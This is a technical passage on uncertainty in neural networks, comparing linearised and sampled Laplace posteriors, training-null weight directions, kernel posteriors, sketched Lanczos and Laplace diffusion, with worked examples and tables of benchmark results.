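Schmitt and colleagues proved that the relative error of linearisation vanishes with more data, but their conditions can hold only in directions that the data determine. In those directions, the weight variance shrinks roughly as 1/N. The correction to the linearised variance contains the square of the weight variance, so it shrinks as 1/N relative to the linearised variance. In the chain of ten weights, the exact variance exceeds the linearised one by 59% when each weight's variance is 0.1, and by 5% when it is 0.01.

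*Rapid Uncertainty Quantification on a Latent Field using Fisher Information* (Daningburg, Lovell and colleagues, 2026) states the result for standard deviations. If every deviation of the weights is scaled by a small factor ε and the slope is not zero, the ratio of the sampled to the linearised standard deviation is 1 plus a term of order ε². In the height-gauge example the linearised variance is zero for any spread of angles, so the ratio never approaches 1.

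The Gaussian approximation to the posterior also becomes more accurate with more data under similar conditions. *Bayesian Model Comparison for Nonlinear State Space Models without Posterior Sampling* (2026) finds that if the posterior precision grows in proportion to the number of observations N, the leading relative correction to the Laplace estimate of p(D) shrinks as 1/N.

Neither result helps in a direction that the data leave undetermined. There, the prior sets the posterior's width, however many examples of the same kind are added. With n observations of y = 1 at x = 1 instead of one, the two-weight network's Hessian has 100n on the diagonal and 100n − 2 off it. The posterior variance along (1, 1), where both weights rise together, is 1/(200n − 2), which vanishes as n grows. The variance along (1, −1), where one weight rises as the other falls, is 1/2 for every n. This second direction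 is training-null, meaning that moving along it changes no training prediction to first order.

| Output variance at x = 1 | n = 1 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Sampled | 0.1350 | 0.1251 |

Increasing the data from one observation to a hundred raises the ratio of the two variances from 13.5 to about 1,250. The sampled variance is too large, because a hundred observations determine the slope to about ±0.01. As with one observation, the excess comes from the straight-line shape of the Gaussian posterior.

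A stronger prior reduces the variance along such directions. With one observation, raising α from 1 to 10 lowers the variance along (1, −1) from 0.5 to 0.05. The sampled variance drops to 0.0113, compared with a linearised variance of 0.0100. The stronger prior also adds bias, reducing the slope of the MAP network from 0.99 to 0.90.

In other models the sampled variance is more reliable. Daningburg and colleagues inferred the forces between a neutron and an atomic nucleus from 8,298 scattering measurements, using a Gaussian process prior and a differentiable solver of the Schrödinger equation. Their model has no neural network, but it propagates uncertainty by the same formula. Linearisation is exact for the forces, which are linear in the fitted coefficients, but not for the predicted scattering. They checked the scattering uncertainty by drawing coefficients from the posterior and solving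 the equation exactly for each draw. For neutrons on tantalum, far from the fitted data, the linearised band was too wide near a sharp minimum of the scattering curve, and the sampled distribution was skewed and displaced from the fitted curve. They used the sampled width wherever the linearised width was large.

### A test along each posterior direction

Some networks produce a much larger gap. In *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) fitted a network with 18 weights to 50 simulated measurements of orbital speed at different distances from the centre of a galaxy. They used the fitted curve to estimate the mass within a given radius. The true mass was 0.851, and the linearised weight posterior gave 0.863 ± 0.015. A spline, a smooth curve whose exact posterior has a closed form, gave 0.862 with almost the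 same uncertainty.

When Ibata and colleagues instead ran the full network on weights drawn from the same posterior, the interval for the mass stretched from 0.47 to 8.50. They traced the failure to directions in weight space along which changes in different parts of the network nearly cancel. The data barely constrained these directions, so one standard deviation was a large step. Along one of them, the speed at the chosen radius rose from 0.626 to 1.42 with a step forward and to 1.36 with a step backward. If the speed were linear in the weights, one of the two steps would have lowered it.

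The measurement error at that radius is about 0.018, so a shift of nearly 0.8 is more than forty times the error. The data rule out such a curve unless the shift falls entirely between neighbouring measurements. As in the two-weight network, the Gaussian posterior gives substantial probability to weights that fit badly.

Ibata and colleagues propose a test that detects these directions in advance. For a direction v along which the posterior has standard deviation σᵥ, they compute

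Q(v) = σᵥ‖J v‖ / (½‖f(θ* + σᵥv) + f(θ* − σᵥv) − 2f(θ*)‖)

The bars denote the size of a change in the whole curve, measured over a grid of inputs. The numerator is the first-order change for a step of one standard deviation. The denominator is the difference between the starting curve and the average of the curves after a forward and a backward step. It is zero if the network is linear along v, and equals the second-order change if the network is quadratic. Q is therefore large when the first-order change dominates and below 1 when the curvature does.

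Ibata and colleagues applied the test to the 12 directions that survived a numerical cut-off on the curvature. Q ranged from 0.002 to 5 × 10⁸, and the extreme interval came from the five directions with Q below 1. They recommend checking such a direction by refitting, reconsidering the cut-off or adding a prior, and advise against deleting it without reporting it.

A threshold of 1 is lenient. For a quadratic output at a single input, the second-order formula implies that curvature along v adds 2/Q² times the linearised variance along v. At Q = 1, the sampled variance along v is therefore three times the linearised variance. Keeping the excess below 10% requires a Q of at least 4.5.

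### Refitting the network on perturbed data

Ibata and colleagues also compared the linearised prediction with full nonlinear refits. They created 48 datasets by adding new noise to the fitted curve and trained the network on each, starting from the original solution. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained the network from the standard starting weights, so the fit could reach a different minimum.

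| Spread of the refits divided by the linearised prediction | From the fitted weights | From the standard start |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital speed curve | 1.13 (1.02 to 1.22) | 1.30 (1.02 to 1.45) |
| Epicyclic frequency | 1.36 (1.02 to 1.67) | 2.27 (1.04 to 3.01) |

The ratios compare standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. The linearised prediction was less accurate for the epicyclic frequency, the rate at which a slightly displaced star oscillates around its orbit. This frequency depends on the slope of the curve as well as its height.

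Curvature does not clearly explain the whole shortfall. If second-order terms caused it, the relative error should shrink in proportion to the noise. Ibata and colleagues varied the noise from one eighth to twice its normal level, and the mismatch stayed between 30% and 38% of the predicted change. Replacing the GGN with the exact Hessian changed the typical predicted width by only 0.25%. Ibata and colleagues name the numerical cut-off, nonlinearity and jumps between solutions as the three remaining candidates.

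Refitting also differs from sampling the weight posterior. Training on slightly different data moves the weights only as far as the change in data requires, so it rarely moves them in directions the data leave undetermined. This is how refitting could widen the curve's error band by 13% while sampling weights widened the mass interval from 0.03 to 8. The agreement supports linearisation for the response to new noise, but it doesn't test the variance that comes from the prior.

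In their larger experiment, Ibata and colleagues fitted an 800-weight network to the simulated positions and velocities of 500,000 stars to infer the vertical gravitational force in a galaxy. Without a prior, the data determined only 96 of the 800 directions in weight space to numerical precision, and the full set of weights had no finite covariance. A Gaussian prior on the weights gave every direction a finite variance. They then drew 24 new star catalogues and trained a network from scratch on each. The spread of the inferred force across these networks was 0.90 ± 0.07 times the linearised prediction for repeated datasets. The linearised posterior variance, which includes the prior's contribution, was slightly larger.

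The refits and the linearised calculation gave nearly the same distribution for the density at the galaxy's midplane, but the estimate was 2.8 standard deviations below the true value. Refits with the same network share its systematic error, so that error does not show up in their spread.

### What the ratio costs and misses

Once the directions are available, computing Q takes two extra runs of the network per direction, or 24 runs for the galaxy curve. A large network has too many directions to test each one. With a million weights, a thousand training examples and one output, at least 999,000 directions change no training prediction to first order, so testing them all would take about two million runs over the chosen inputs. A few hundred random draws from the posterior would take far less computation.

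The ratio also misses nonlinearity from odd-order terms, which cancel between the forward and backward steps. For tanh(θ) around zero, the two steps change the output by equal and opposite amounts, so the denominator is zero and Q is infinite for any s. Yet at s = 3 the linearised variance is twelve times too large.

Q can also miss curvature that appears only when several weights change together. In the chain of ten weights, the output is linear in each weight separately, so Q is infinite along all ten weight axes. Yet at s² = 0.5 the exact variance is more than eleven times the linearised one. Along the direction in which all ten weights increase equally, Q is 0.8. Because the posterior variance is the same in every direction, the weight axes and a set that includes this shared direction are equally valid choices, and the result depends on which set the software returns. Hendeby and Gustafsson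 found a related flaw in the unscented transform, which estimates a variance from a few runs along separate directions. For the sum of two squares, it gave a variance of 8 instead of the true value of 4, because runs along single directions contain no information about mixed second derivatives.

The test also does not cover directions below the numerical cut-off. In the galaxy fit, raising the cut-off tenfold reduced the predicted width of the epicyclic frequency by 22%, while lowering it tenfold had no effect.

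Daningburg and colleagues used a check that does not require choosing directions. They drew complete weight deviations from the posterior, multiplied them by ε and compared the sampled width with the linearised width as ε rose from near 0 to 1. The sampled width includes the effects of every order of nonlinearity and every mixed derivative. But the draws come from a Gaussian posterior, so a large gap at ε = 1 can come from real variation that linearisation misses or from weights that are inconsistent with the data. Computing the training loss of the drawn weights helps to distinguish these two causes.

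## Weight changes that leave training predictions unchanged

A network with more weights than training outputs has training-null directions. The data cannot constrain the weights along these directions, so the Gaussian posterior keeps the full prior variance 1/α there. In the two-weight network, a single null direction produced nearly all of the excess sampled variance. A large network can have millions of null directions, and researchers disagree about how to handle them. Some methods include them along with the other directions, while others use only the null directions or exclude them.

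### Splitting the weight space in two

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses the GGN to separate the null directions from the rest. The null directions make up the kernel of the GGN, the set of vectors it maps to zero. (This kernel is unrelated to the covariance kernel of a Gaussian process.) The directions at right angles to the kernel make up the image. Every weight change is the sum of a part in the kernel and a part in the image.

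The posterior covariance splits in the same way. If the GGN has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, then

Σ = ∑ vᵢvᵢᵀ/(λᵢ + α) + (1/α) ∑ vᵢvᵢᵀ

where the first sum runs over the directions with λᵢ > 0 and the second over those with λᵢ = 0.

The number of non-zero eigenvalues, called the rank, is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. This bound guarantees null directions only if the network has more weights than that. The standard MNIST training set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images with ten outputs each, so the bound does not guarantee any null directions in the 44,000-weight network that Roy and colleagues trained on it. In practice the eigenvalues fall off so fast that it matters little whether a direction is exactly null. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, measured an exponential decay. A direction whose eigenvalue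 is far below α has a posterior variance of almost exactly 1/α, like a null direction. Which directions count as part of the kernel therefore depends on a numerical cut-off.

The linearised network's training predictions depend only on the image part of a weight change, because the Jacobian at the training inputs maps the kernel part to zero. The real network's predictions also depend on the kernel part, because the weight settings that give the same training predictions generally form a curved surface. The kernel is the flat space tangent to this surface at θ*, so a long step within the kernel leaves the surface and changes the training predictions.

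### One observation and two weights

Take the network f(x) = w1·w2·x again, now with a single observation y = 1.1 at x = 1, noise variance 1 and α = 0.1. The loss is

L = ½(w1·w2 − 1.1)² + 0.05(w1² + w2²)

One of its two equally good minima is at (1, 1), where the Jacobian at x = 1 is (1, 1), so every entry of the GGN is 1. The GGN's eigenvalues are 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so the posterior variances in those directions are 1/2.1 = 0.476 and 1/0.1 = 10.

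The linearised variance is 2 × 0.476 = 0.95, and the null direction adds nothing to it. In the real network, moving one standard deviation along (1, −1), a distance of 3.16, gives the weights (3.24, −1.24) and a prediction of −4, about five noise standard deviations below the observation. The weights that give the same prediction as (1, 1) lie on the hyperbola w1·w2 = 1, and a straight step along (1, −1) leaves that curve immediately.

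Let a be the deviation along (1, 1) and b the deviation along (1, −1). The real output at x = 1 is then exactly

f = 1 + √2·a + a²/2 − b²/2

The last term lowers the prediction whether b increases or decreases. It shifts the sampled mean from 1 to −3.8 and raises the sampled variance to 0.95 + 0.11 + 50 = 51. About two thirds of the sampled networks have a negative slope. Numerical integration over the exact posterior gives a mean of 0.81 and a variance of 0.85, so linearisation comes close to the exact values, unlike sampling from the Gaussian.

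| Covariance from | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1) | Linearised variance | Sampled variance | Sampled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGN | 0.476 | 10 | 0.95 | 51.1 | −3.8 |
| Exact Hessian | 0.5 | 5 | 1.00 | 13.6 | −1.25 |

The exact Hessian reduces the damage. The trained network predicts 1, slightly below the observed 1.1, so a step along (1, −1) worsens the fit by lowering the prediction. The exact Hessian includes this effect and the GGN does not, so using the exact Hessian doubles the precision along (1, −1) from 0.1 to 0.2.

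Adding weights widens the gap between the sampled and linearised variances. A model that sums 100 such products, each with its own two weights, can fit the same observation with the same α. One of its best weight settings has all 200 weights at 0.1. The data still determine one direction, with the same eigenvalue of 2, so the linearised variance is still 0.95. The other 199 directions are null, and the sampled variance rises to about 9,950.

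### Null on the training set or null everywhere

In the two-weight network, the Jacobian at (1, 1) is (x, x) for every input x, so the direction (1, −1) is null at new inputs as well. Many real networks also have directions that are null at every input. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights and bias that feed the unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's output unchanged at every input. Each hidden ReLU unit whose weights are not all zero therefore contributes at least one direction that no amount of data can determine.

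Other directions are null only on the training set. An example is the straight line w0 + w1·x with a single observation at x = 1, again with noise variance 1 and α = 0.1. Its Jacobian at x = 1 is (1, 1), so its GGN and posterior covariance are identical to those of the two-weight network. But raising w0 by t and lowering w1 by t changes the prediction at x by t(1 − x), which is zero at x = 1 and −2t at x = 3. The linearised variance at x = 3 is 23.8, of which the null direction contributes 20. An error bar at x = 3 should include this contribution, because the single observation leaves the line free to pivot around x = 1.

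The weight covariance alone cannot separate the two cases. The Jacobian at the new input can, because it maps a direction that is null everywhere to zero. The three treatments of null directions give these linearised variances for the two models:

| Directions kept | Line, x = 1 | Line, x = 3 | Two-weight network, x = 1 | Two-weight network, x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 23.8 | 0.95 | 8.6 |
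| Null only | 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All except null | 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 8.6 |

In the two-weight network, keeping only the null direction removes the uncertainty in the slope that the noisy observation leaves, while dropping it removes most of the line's uncertainty at x = 3.

### Evidence that null directions cause the misfit

Networks sampled from a Laplace posterior often underfit, meaning that they fit the training data much worse than the trained network does. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the GGN's kernel. They tested the explanation on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, which was small enough for them to compute the whole GGN. They built the GGN from subsets of the training images of different sizes, because a smaller subset gives a lower rank and a larger kernel. For each subset, they drew weights from the posterior and measured the training accuracy of the real network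 with those weights. The sampled networks underfitted less as the rank increased.

The trend fits the explanation but does not isolate the kernel's effect, because each added training image also raises eigenvalues outside the kernel. The posterior therefore becomes narrower in both parts of the weight space.

In a smaller experiment, Roy and colleagues fitted a network with two hidden layers of ten units to a sine curve and sampled the kernel and image parts of the weight change separately. With the kernel part alone, the real network's predictions varied widely at the training inputs, while the linearised network's predictions did not vary there. They found the same pattern in a convolutional network that separated two clusters of points.

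More data can shrink the kernel only by removing directions that are null on the training set but not at every input. A second observation at a different x leaves the rank at 1 for the two-weight network but raises it to 2 for the line, which then has no null direction.

### Keeping every direction

The linearised Laplace approximation keeps the whole covariance of the weights, as Bayes' rule does for the linearised model with Gaussian noise. A weight direction that leaves the training predictions unchanged then adds variance only at inputs where it changes the prediction.

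Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, object that this leaves some variance on the training inputs. For a network with one output and noise variance 1, they prove that the variance at any training input lies between

γ²/(γ² + α) and λ²/(λ² + α)

where γ and λ are the smallest and largest singular values of the stacked training Jacobians. In the one-observation example both singular values are √2, so both bounds equal 0.95. They conclude that linearised Laplace underfits.

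That conclusion does not follow from their definition. They say a posterior underfits if its mean prediction on the training data differs from that of the trained network, but the mean of the linearised model equals the trained network's prediction at every input. Some variance at a training input is also correct when the observation is noisy, as the exact value of 0.85 in the example shows. The objection is stronger for data with almost no noise, such as clearly labelled images, and Miani and colleagues restrict their argument to such data.

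### Keeping only the null directions

For low-noise data, Miani and colleagues propose a Gaussian centred on θ* with variance 1/α along every null direction and zero along all others. The linearised variance is zero at every training input. It is positive at a new input if the Jacobian there is not a linear combination of the training Jacobians. The line meets this condition at x = 3, but the two-weight network never does, so its variance is zero everywhere.

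To sample from this kernel posterior, the algorithm starts with a random vector that has variance 1/α in every direction and removes its image part. Doing this directly requires inverting a matrix with one row for every training output, so the algorithm uses von Neumann's method of alternating projections instead. A vector in the kernel has to be null for every batch of training data, so the algorithm removes the part that affects the first batch, then the part that affects the second, and so on. Removing the second part can bring back some of the first, so it repeats the cycle.

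The quadratic curve w0 + w1·x + w2·x² illustrates the steps. With observations at x = −1 and x = 1, the training Jacobians are (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The only null direction is (1, 0, −1), and moving the weights along it changes the prediction in proportion to 1 − x². Suppose the random vector is (1, 0, 0).

| Stage | Vector |
|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) |
| After removing the part along (1, −1, 1) | (0.667, 0.333, −0.333) |
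| After removing the part along (1, 1, 1) | (0.444, 0.111, −0.556) |
| After a second full cycle | (0.494, 0.012, −0.506) |
| Limit | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |

The error shrinks ninefold per cycle here. It shrinks more slowly if the Jacobians of different batches point in nearly the same direction.

Each cycle takes about as much computation as one pass over the data during training. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights, plus some small matrices for the batches, whose size grows with the square of the number of outputs. For networks with many outputs, Miani and colleagues therefore preserve only the loss on each training example, to first order, and let the outputs change. This version ran on an image classifier with 28 million weights, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 85.5%.

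The variance is mainly used to flag unfamiliar inputs. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input receives a higher variance than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a network trained on pictures of clothing and shown handwritten digits, the kernel posterior scored 0.86, while the trained network's own class probabilities scored 0.71. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown photographs of house numbers, the scores were 0.88 and 0.87. The zero-variance theorem does not fully cover these tests, because the familiar test images are not training images and usually have some variance too.

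Miani and colleagues also compared the kernel posterior with linearised Laplace on a network of 4 million weights trained on photographs of faces. They left three groups of faces out of the training data and used these groups, along with photographs of food, as unfamiliar inputs:

| Method | Food | Bald | Eyeglasses | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions, Lanczos algorithm | 0.954 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
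| Null only, Lanczos algorithm | 0.954 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Null only, alternating projections | 0.958 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 0.957 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The Lanczos algorithm finds the leading eigenvectors of the GGN using matrix-vector products, without storing the matrix. When both posteriors used it, their scores were the same, so the kernel posterior's small advantage in the third row comes from the algorithm used to compute it. Directions that the data determine well have a variance far below 1/α, so keeping or removing them hardly changes which inputs rank as unfamiliar.

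### A smaller summary of the determined directions

If only the score matters, there is no need to draw weights. The linearised variance of the kernel posterior at x is, up to the factor 1/α,

‖J(x)‖² − ‖J(x)U‖²

where the columns of U are the eigenvectors of the image. The expression takes the squared size of the whole Jacobian and subtracts the part in directions that the data determine. Storing k eigenvectors takes k times the memory of the network itself, which limits k. For a network with 200 million weights, 100 eigenvectors fill 80 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

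The sketched Lanczos method compresses each vector as soon as the algorithm produces it. A random transform reduces the vector's P entries to a much smaller number, s, while approximately preserving lengths and angles. With s at one million, the 100 compressed vectors in this example take 0.4 gigabytes, plus 0.8 gigabytes for the transform. The required s grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. The method takes about as long as the ordinary algorithm, which needs k passes over the training data. It gives a variance for any input but no samples from the posterior.

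In the sketched Lanczos experiments, Miani and colleagues gave each method enough memory for about three copies of the network. Their method scored 0.72 on average for the left-out groups of faces, and the uncompressed all-directions and null-only versions again had equal scores, at 0.67. With a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, their method scored 0.76 and both uncompressed versions scored 0.67.

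The weakest result came from a 15,000-weight network trained on digits and tested on pictures of clothing. The sketched method scored 0.26 and the uncompressed methods 0.27, so the clothing usually received lower variance than the digits. An ensemble scored 0.94. The uncompressed methods can subtract only about three directions within this memory limit, so their variance is close to the squared length of the Jacobian, which is not necessarily larger for unfamiliar inputs.

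### Dropping the null directions

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, instead keep only the d directions with the largest GGN eigenvalues and fix the weights in all others. They do this because they want to run the real network on sampled weights. Each flat direction may have little effect, but there are so many that together they can make the sampled intervals far too wide. In the one-observation example, sampling only along (1, 1) gives a variance of 1.07 rather than 51.

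Edeling and Coveney also give the data less weight by using the average loss, so the whole dataset counts as much as a single observation. The usual posterior sums the loss over all N examples, so the variance in a well-determined direction shrinks as 1/N. With 100 observations of the line at x = 1, the usual linearised variance there is 0.01, while the average-loss version stays at 0.95.

To choose d, they add directions until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of held-out observations. They tested this on a sum of two sine waves with noise, using a network with 2,701 weights, and on the measured strength of concrete, using about a million weights:

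| Data | Directions needed, average loss | Directions needed, summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, 50 training points | 2 | 31 |
| Sine waves, 1,000 training points | 2 | 43 |
| Concrete, about 930 training points | 3 | More than 50 |

With the summed loss and 1,000 points, some of the 43 directions were weakly determined, and the average of the sampled networks no longer followed the data well. Linearising fixed the average, but with 50 directions, intervals meant to cover 95% of the observations covered only about 40%.

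This comparison favours the average loss, but the reason is questionable because the intervals include only uncertainty about the function, while the held-out observations also contain noise. With 1,000 points, a correct interval for the function should be narrow and miss many observations. The intervals can therefore be calibrated to the observations only if the weight uncertainty also accounts for the noise. Adding the noise variance to the summed-loss intervals would test more directly whether they are too narrow.

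The method is cheap. The Lanczos algorithm runs for d + 10 steps, each of which needs one product with the GGN, so two directions take 12 products and no retraining. Edeling and Coveney applied it to REINVENT, a network with 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of characters. They estimated the GGN from 2,000 of the 1.25 million training strings and counted how many of 10,000 generated strings described valid molecules:

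| Directions kept | Summed loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained network) | 8,692 | 8,692 |
| 1 | 8,709 | 6,863 |
| 2 | 8,753 | 5,279 |
| 3 | 8,732 | 4,435 |

Removing the null directions can still leave a network with poor predictions if the posterior is too wide in the remaining directions. The leading directions change the training predictions most, and a posterior based on the average loss allows large steps along them.

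The dropped directions also account for most of the possible uncertainty at new inputs. For the line with one observation, dropping them reduces the variance at x = 3 from 23.8 to 3.8. This loss is hard to see in the tests because they measured coverage on data held out from the same datasets.

### Equivalent weights with different covariances

The covariance of the weights also depends on which of several equivalent settings the training happens to reach. The two-weight network computes the same function at (1, 1) and at (2, 0.5). At (2, 0.5) the Jacobian for x = 1 is (0.5, 2), so the determined direction has turned and its eigenvalue has risen from 2 to 4.25. With the same observation and prior precision, the output variances at x = 1 are

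| Centre of the Gaussian | Linearised | Sampled | Sampled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.952 | 51.1 | −3.8 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.977 | 13.8 | −1.3 |

Both Gaussians describe uncertainty around the same function. The linearised variance changes by less than 3% between them, but the sampled variance falls by almost three quarters.

Roy and colleagues trace this to the rule for changing variables. Under a smooth change of the weights that preserves the function, the GGN gains a factor of the transformation's derivative on each side, while the prior term, α times the identity, stays fixed, so their sum does not transform consistently. Rescaling the prior along with the weights would remove the difference. If the prior variances at (2, 0.5) were 40 and 2.5 instead of 10 and 10, the linearised variance would be 0.952 again and the sampled variance 51.1.

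Weight decay limits the problem in this small case because it favors (1, 1) over the other setting. But many practitioners, including Edeling and Coveney, fit the Gaussian around weights they trained with a different penalty or none, and then nothing favors either setting.

Roy and colleagues argue that a posterior should give equivalent weights the same density. With a Gaussian prior, even the exact weight posterior does not do this, because the prior gives higher density to weights closer to zero.

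### Recomputing the directions along the way

A Gaussian draw is one long straight step in weight space. Roy and colleagues replace it with a random walk of many short steps and recompute the GGN after each. They measure the length of a small weight change δ by how much it alters the training predictions, so its squared length is δᵀ GGN δ. Two weight settings are then zero distance apart if they are joined by a smooth path along which no training prediction changes. A random walk that uses such a position-dependent measure of length is called a Riemannian diffusion.

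In the two-weight network, recomputing the null direction along the way keeps the prediction closer to its original value. A single step of length 3.16 from (1, 1) along the null direction changes the prediction from 1 to −4. When the same length is split into ten steps, each along the null direction at the current weights, the prediction ends at 0.78 because the path follows the hyperbola more closely.

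A random walk retains some of the error. A null step of length ℓ multiplies the product w1·w2 by 1 − ℓ²/(w1² + w2²), whether the step goes forwards or backwards, so the reductions add up even when the walk returns to its starting point. Shorter steps do not remove them, because the number of steps a random walk needs to cover the same distance grows as 1/ℓ². The full diffusion equation contains a correction term that cancels this drift. Roy and colleagues omit it because it takes too much computation, citing earlier work that bounds the resulting error.

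One version of the walk moves only along null directions, which gives the kernel posterior without the linearisation. In theory, it leaves the real network's training predictions exactly unchanged, and it gives a positive variance at a new input if some weight setting with the same training predictions gives a different prediction there.

The version that they tested on images, which they call Laplace diffusion, moves only within the image. At each step the algorithm

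1. finds the leading eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ of the GGN at the current weights,
2. draws a random step along each vᵢ, with variance proportional to 1/(λᵢ + α),
3. moves the weights by the sum of these steps and starts again.

Real networks sampled with Laplace diffusion fitted test images far better than those sampled from the ordinary Laplace posterior. Unlike ordinary sampling, Laplace diffusion both drops the null directions and recomputes the GGN. The image tests did not include a single-step Gaussian restricted to the remaining directions, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from recomputing.

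The walk also takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, Roy and colleagues drew 20 samples with a step size of 0.05, so each walk of unit duration took 20 steps. This required 400 eigenvalue computations of 2,000 Lanczos iterations each, whereas an ordinary Laplace posterior needs one such computation. For their CIFAR-10 network of about 270,000 weights, they used 5,000 iterations, and storing the resulting vectors takes more than 5 gigabytes.

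## Predicting in two ways from the same weight posterior

Laplace diffusion addresses underfitting by changing the weight posterior, and still predicts with the real network. The more common remedy is to leave the posterior alone and predict with a linearised network. To compare the two networks, researchers draw weights from the same posterior and average each network's predictions. The real network's average is called the sampled prediction, and the linearised network's average is called the linearised prediction.

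### A classifier with two weights

Immer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that has one input, two weights and the logit

f(x) = 5·tanh(wx + b)

A sigmoid turns the logit into the probability of class 1. The training inputs −6, −4 and −2 belong to class 0, and 2, 4 and 6 belong to class 1. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Only a positive slope w fits these labels, but the data don't determine how steep the step between the classes is or exactly where it lies.

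Because there were so few weights, Immer and colleagues could also draw 100,000 samples from the exact posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This sampling method does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian, but it takes too much computation for most large networks.

The MAP weights are w = 0.41 and b = 0. The GGN gives w a standard deviation of 0.58, so 24% of draws from the Laplace posterior have a negative slope. The exact posterior puts almost no probability on negative slopes, because changing the slope from 0.41 to −0.41 makes the observed labels almost 200 billion times less likely.

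A real network with a negative slope swaps the two classes, usually with high confidence because tanh saturates quickly. Including such networks in the average pulls the predicted probabilities towards one half. The linearised network's output changes less for the same draw. At x = 3, lowering w by one standard deviation, to −0.17, takes the real logit from 4.2 to −2.3 but the linearised logit only to 1.8.

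Numerical integration gives these predictions at x = 3:

| Prediction | Mean logit | Variance of the logit | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP weights alone | 4.2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Linearised, Laplace posterior | 4.2 | 7.5 | 0.90 |
| Sampled, Laplace posterior | 2.2 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Exact posterior | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.98 |

The linearised probability is much closer to the exact one than the sampled probability is, which is consistent with Immer and colleagues' findings across the whole range of inputs. But the linearised variance is about ten times too large. Measuring accuracy would not reveal either error, because all four predictions favour class 1.

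The Gaussian here is almost as wide as the exact posterior of w, which has a standard deviation of 0.57. But the exact posterior is skewed, with its peak close to its steep lower edge, so its mean of about 1.0 lies above the peak. A symmetric Gaussian centred on that peak extends well into the negative slopes.

### Image classifiers

In 2020, Immer and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They built the weight covariance from the GGN, ignoring covariances between layers and approximating each layer's curvature by a product of two smaller matrices.

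| Prediction | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP weights alone | 91.4% | 0.26 | 80.9% | 0.61 |
| Sampled | 84.4% | 0.94 | 21.7% | 2.11 |
| Sampled, narrowed posterior | 91.2% | 0.27 | 80.8% | 0.59 |
| Linearised | 92.3% | 0.24 | 81.4% | 0.60 |

On CIFAR-10, the sampled prediction is not much better than giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which would score 2.30. They chose the prior precision separately for each method, so the sampled prediction did poorly even with a prior tuned for it. The posteriors in the table may therefore differ in width. On smaller datasets, they compared the two predictions across a range of prior precisions, and linearising gave better results at every setting.

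The narrowed posterior comes from a shortcut in an earlier Laplace method. Suppose the two smaller matrices have eigenvalues a and c along some direction. The posterior precision there should be ac + α, but the shortcut uses (a + √α)(c + √α), which is larger by √α(a + c). With α = 1, a = 100 and c = 0, the shortcut reduces the variance from 1 to 1/101, even though the data do not constrain that direction. Narrowing the posterior greatly improved the convolutional networks' predictions, but it barely helped a fully connected network on MNIST, where accuracy was 92.9% with the original posterior, 93.1% with the narrowed one and 98.4% with linearisation.

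Depth makes the sampled prediction worse. Immer and colleagues compared networks with one and two hidden layers of 50 tanh units on eight small classification datasets. Adding the second layer worsened the sampled prediction's negative log-likelihood on all eight, for example from 0.67 to 0.88 on a set of handwritten digits. The linearised prediction's score never changed by more than 0.03. A second layer adds both curvature and redundant weights, so this experiment does not separate their effects.

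Roy and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with the same prior precision for every method:

| Test accuracy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 14.6% | 9.8% | 71.7% |
| Linearised | 92.6% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Laplace diffusion | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.5% |

The sampled prediction does comparatively well on CIFAR-10 because they used a large prior precision there to get meaningful samples at all. They note that the large precision also shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero.

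Linearising reduced accuracy in these tests. The trained networks alone reached 90.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 91.3% on CIFAR-10, about four and five points higher than the linearised predictions. The linearised network has the same mean logits as the trained network, but with ten classes and a different variance for each logit, averaging the probabilities can change which class is most probable.

Roy and colleagues also tested whether the predictions could flag unfamiliar inputs. For the MNIST network tested on pictures of clothing, the AUROC was 0.50 for sampling, 0.76 for linearising and 0.91 for Laplace diffusion. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on photographs of house numbers, the scores were 0.60, 0.85 and 0.86. But the trained networks alone scored 0.91 and 0.88, so weight uncertainty did not clearly help.

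Linearising did improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs in the earlier tests by Immer and colleagues. It raised the score from 0.79 to 0.84 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and from 0.86 to 0.96 for Fashion-MNIST and handwritten digits. On the second pair, the sampled prediction reached 0.95 despite losing seven points of accuracy, so a predictor can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still underfit the familiar ones.

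### Larger networks with a few uncertain layers

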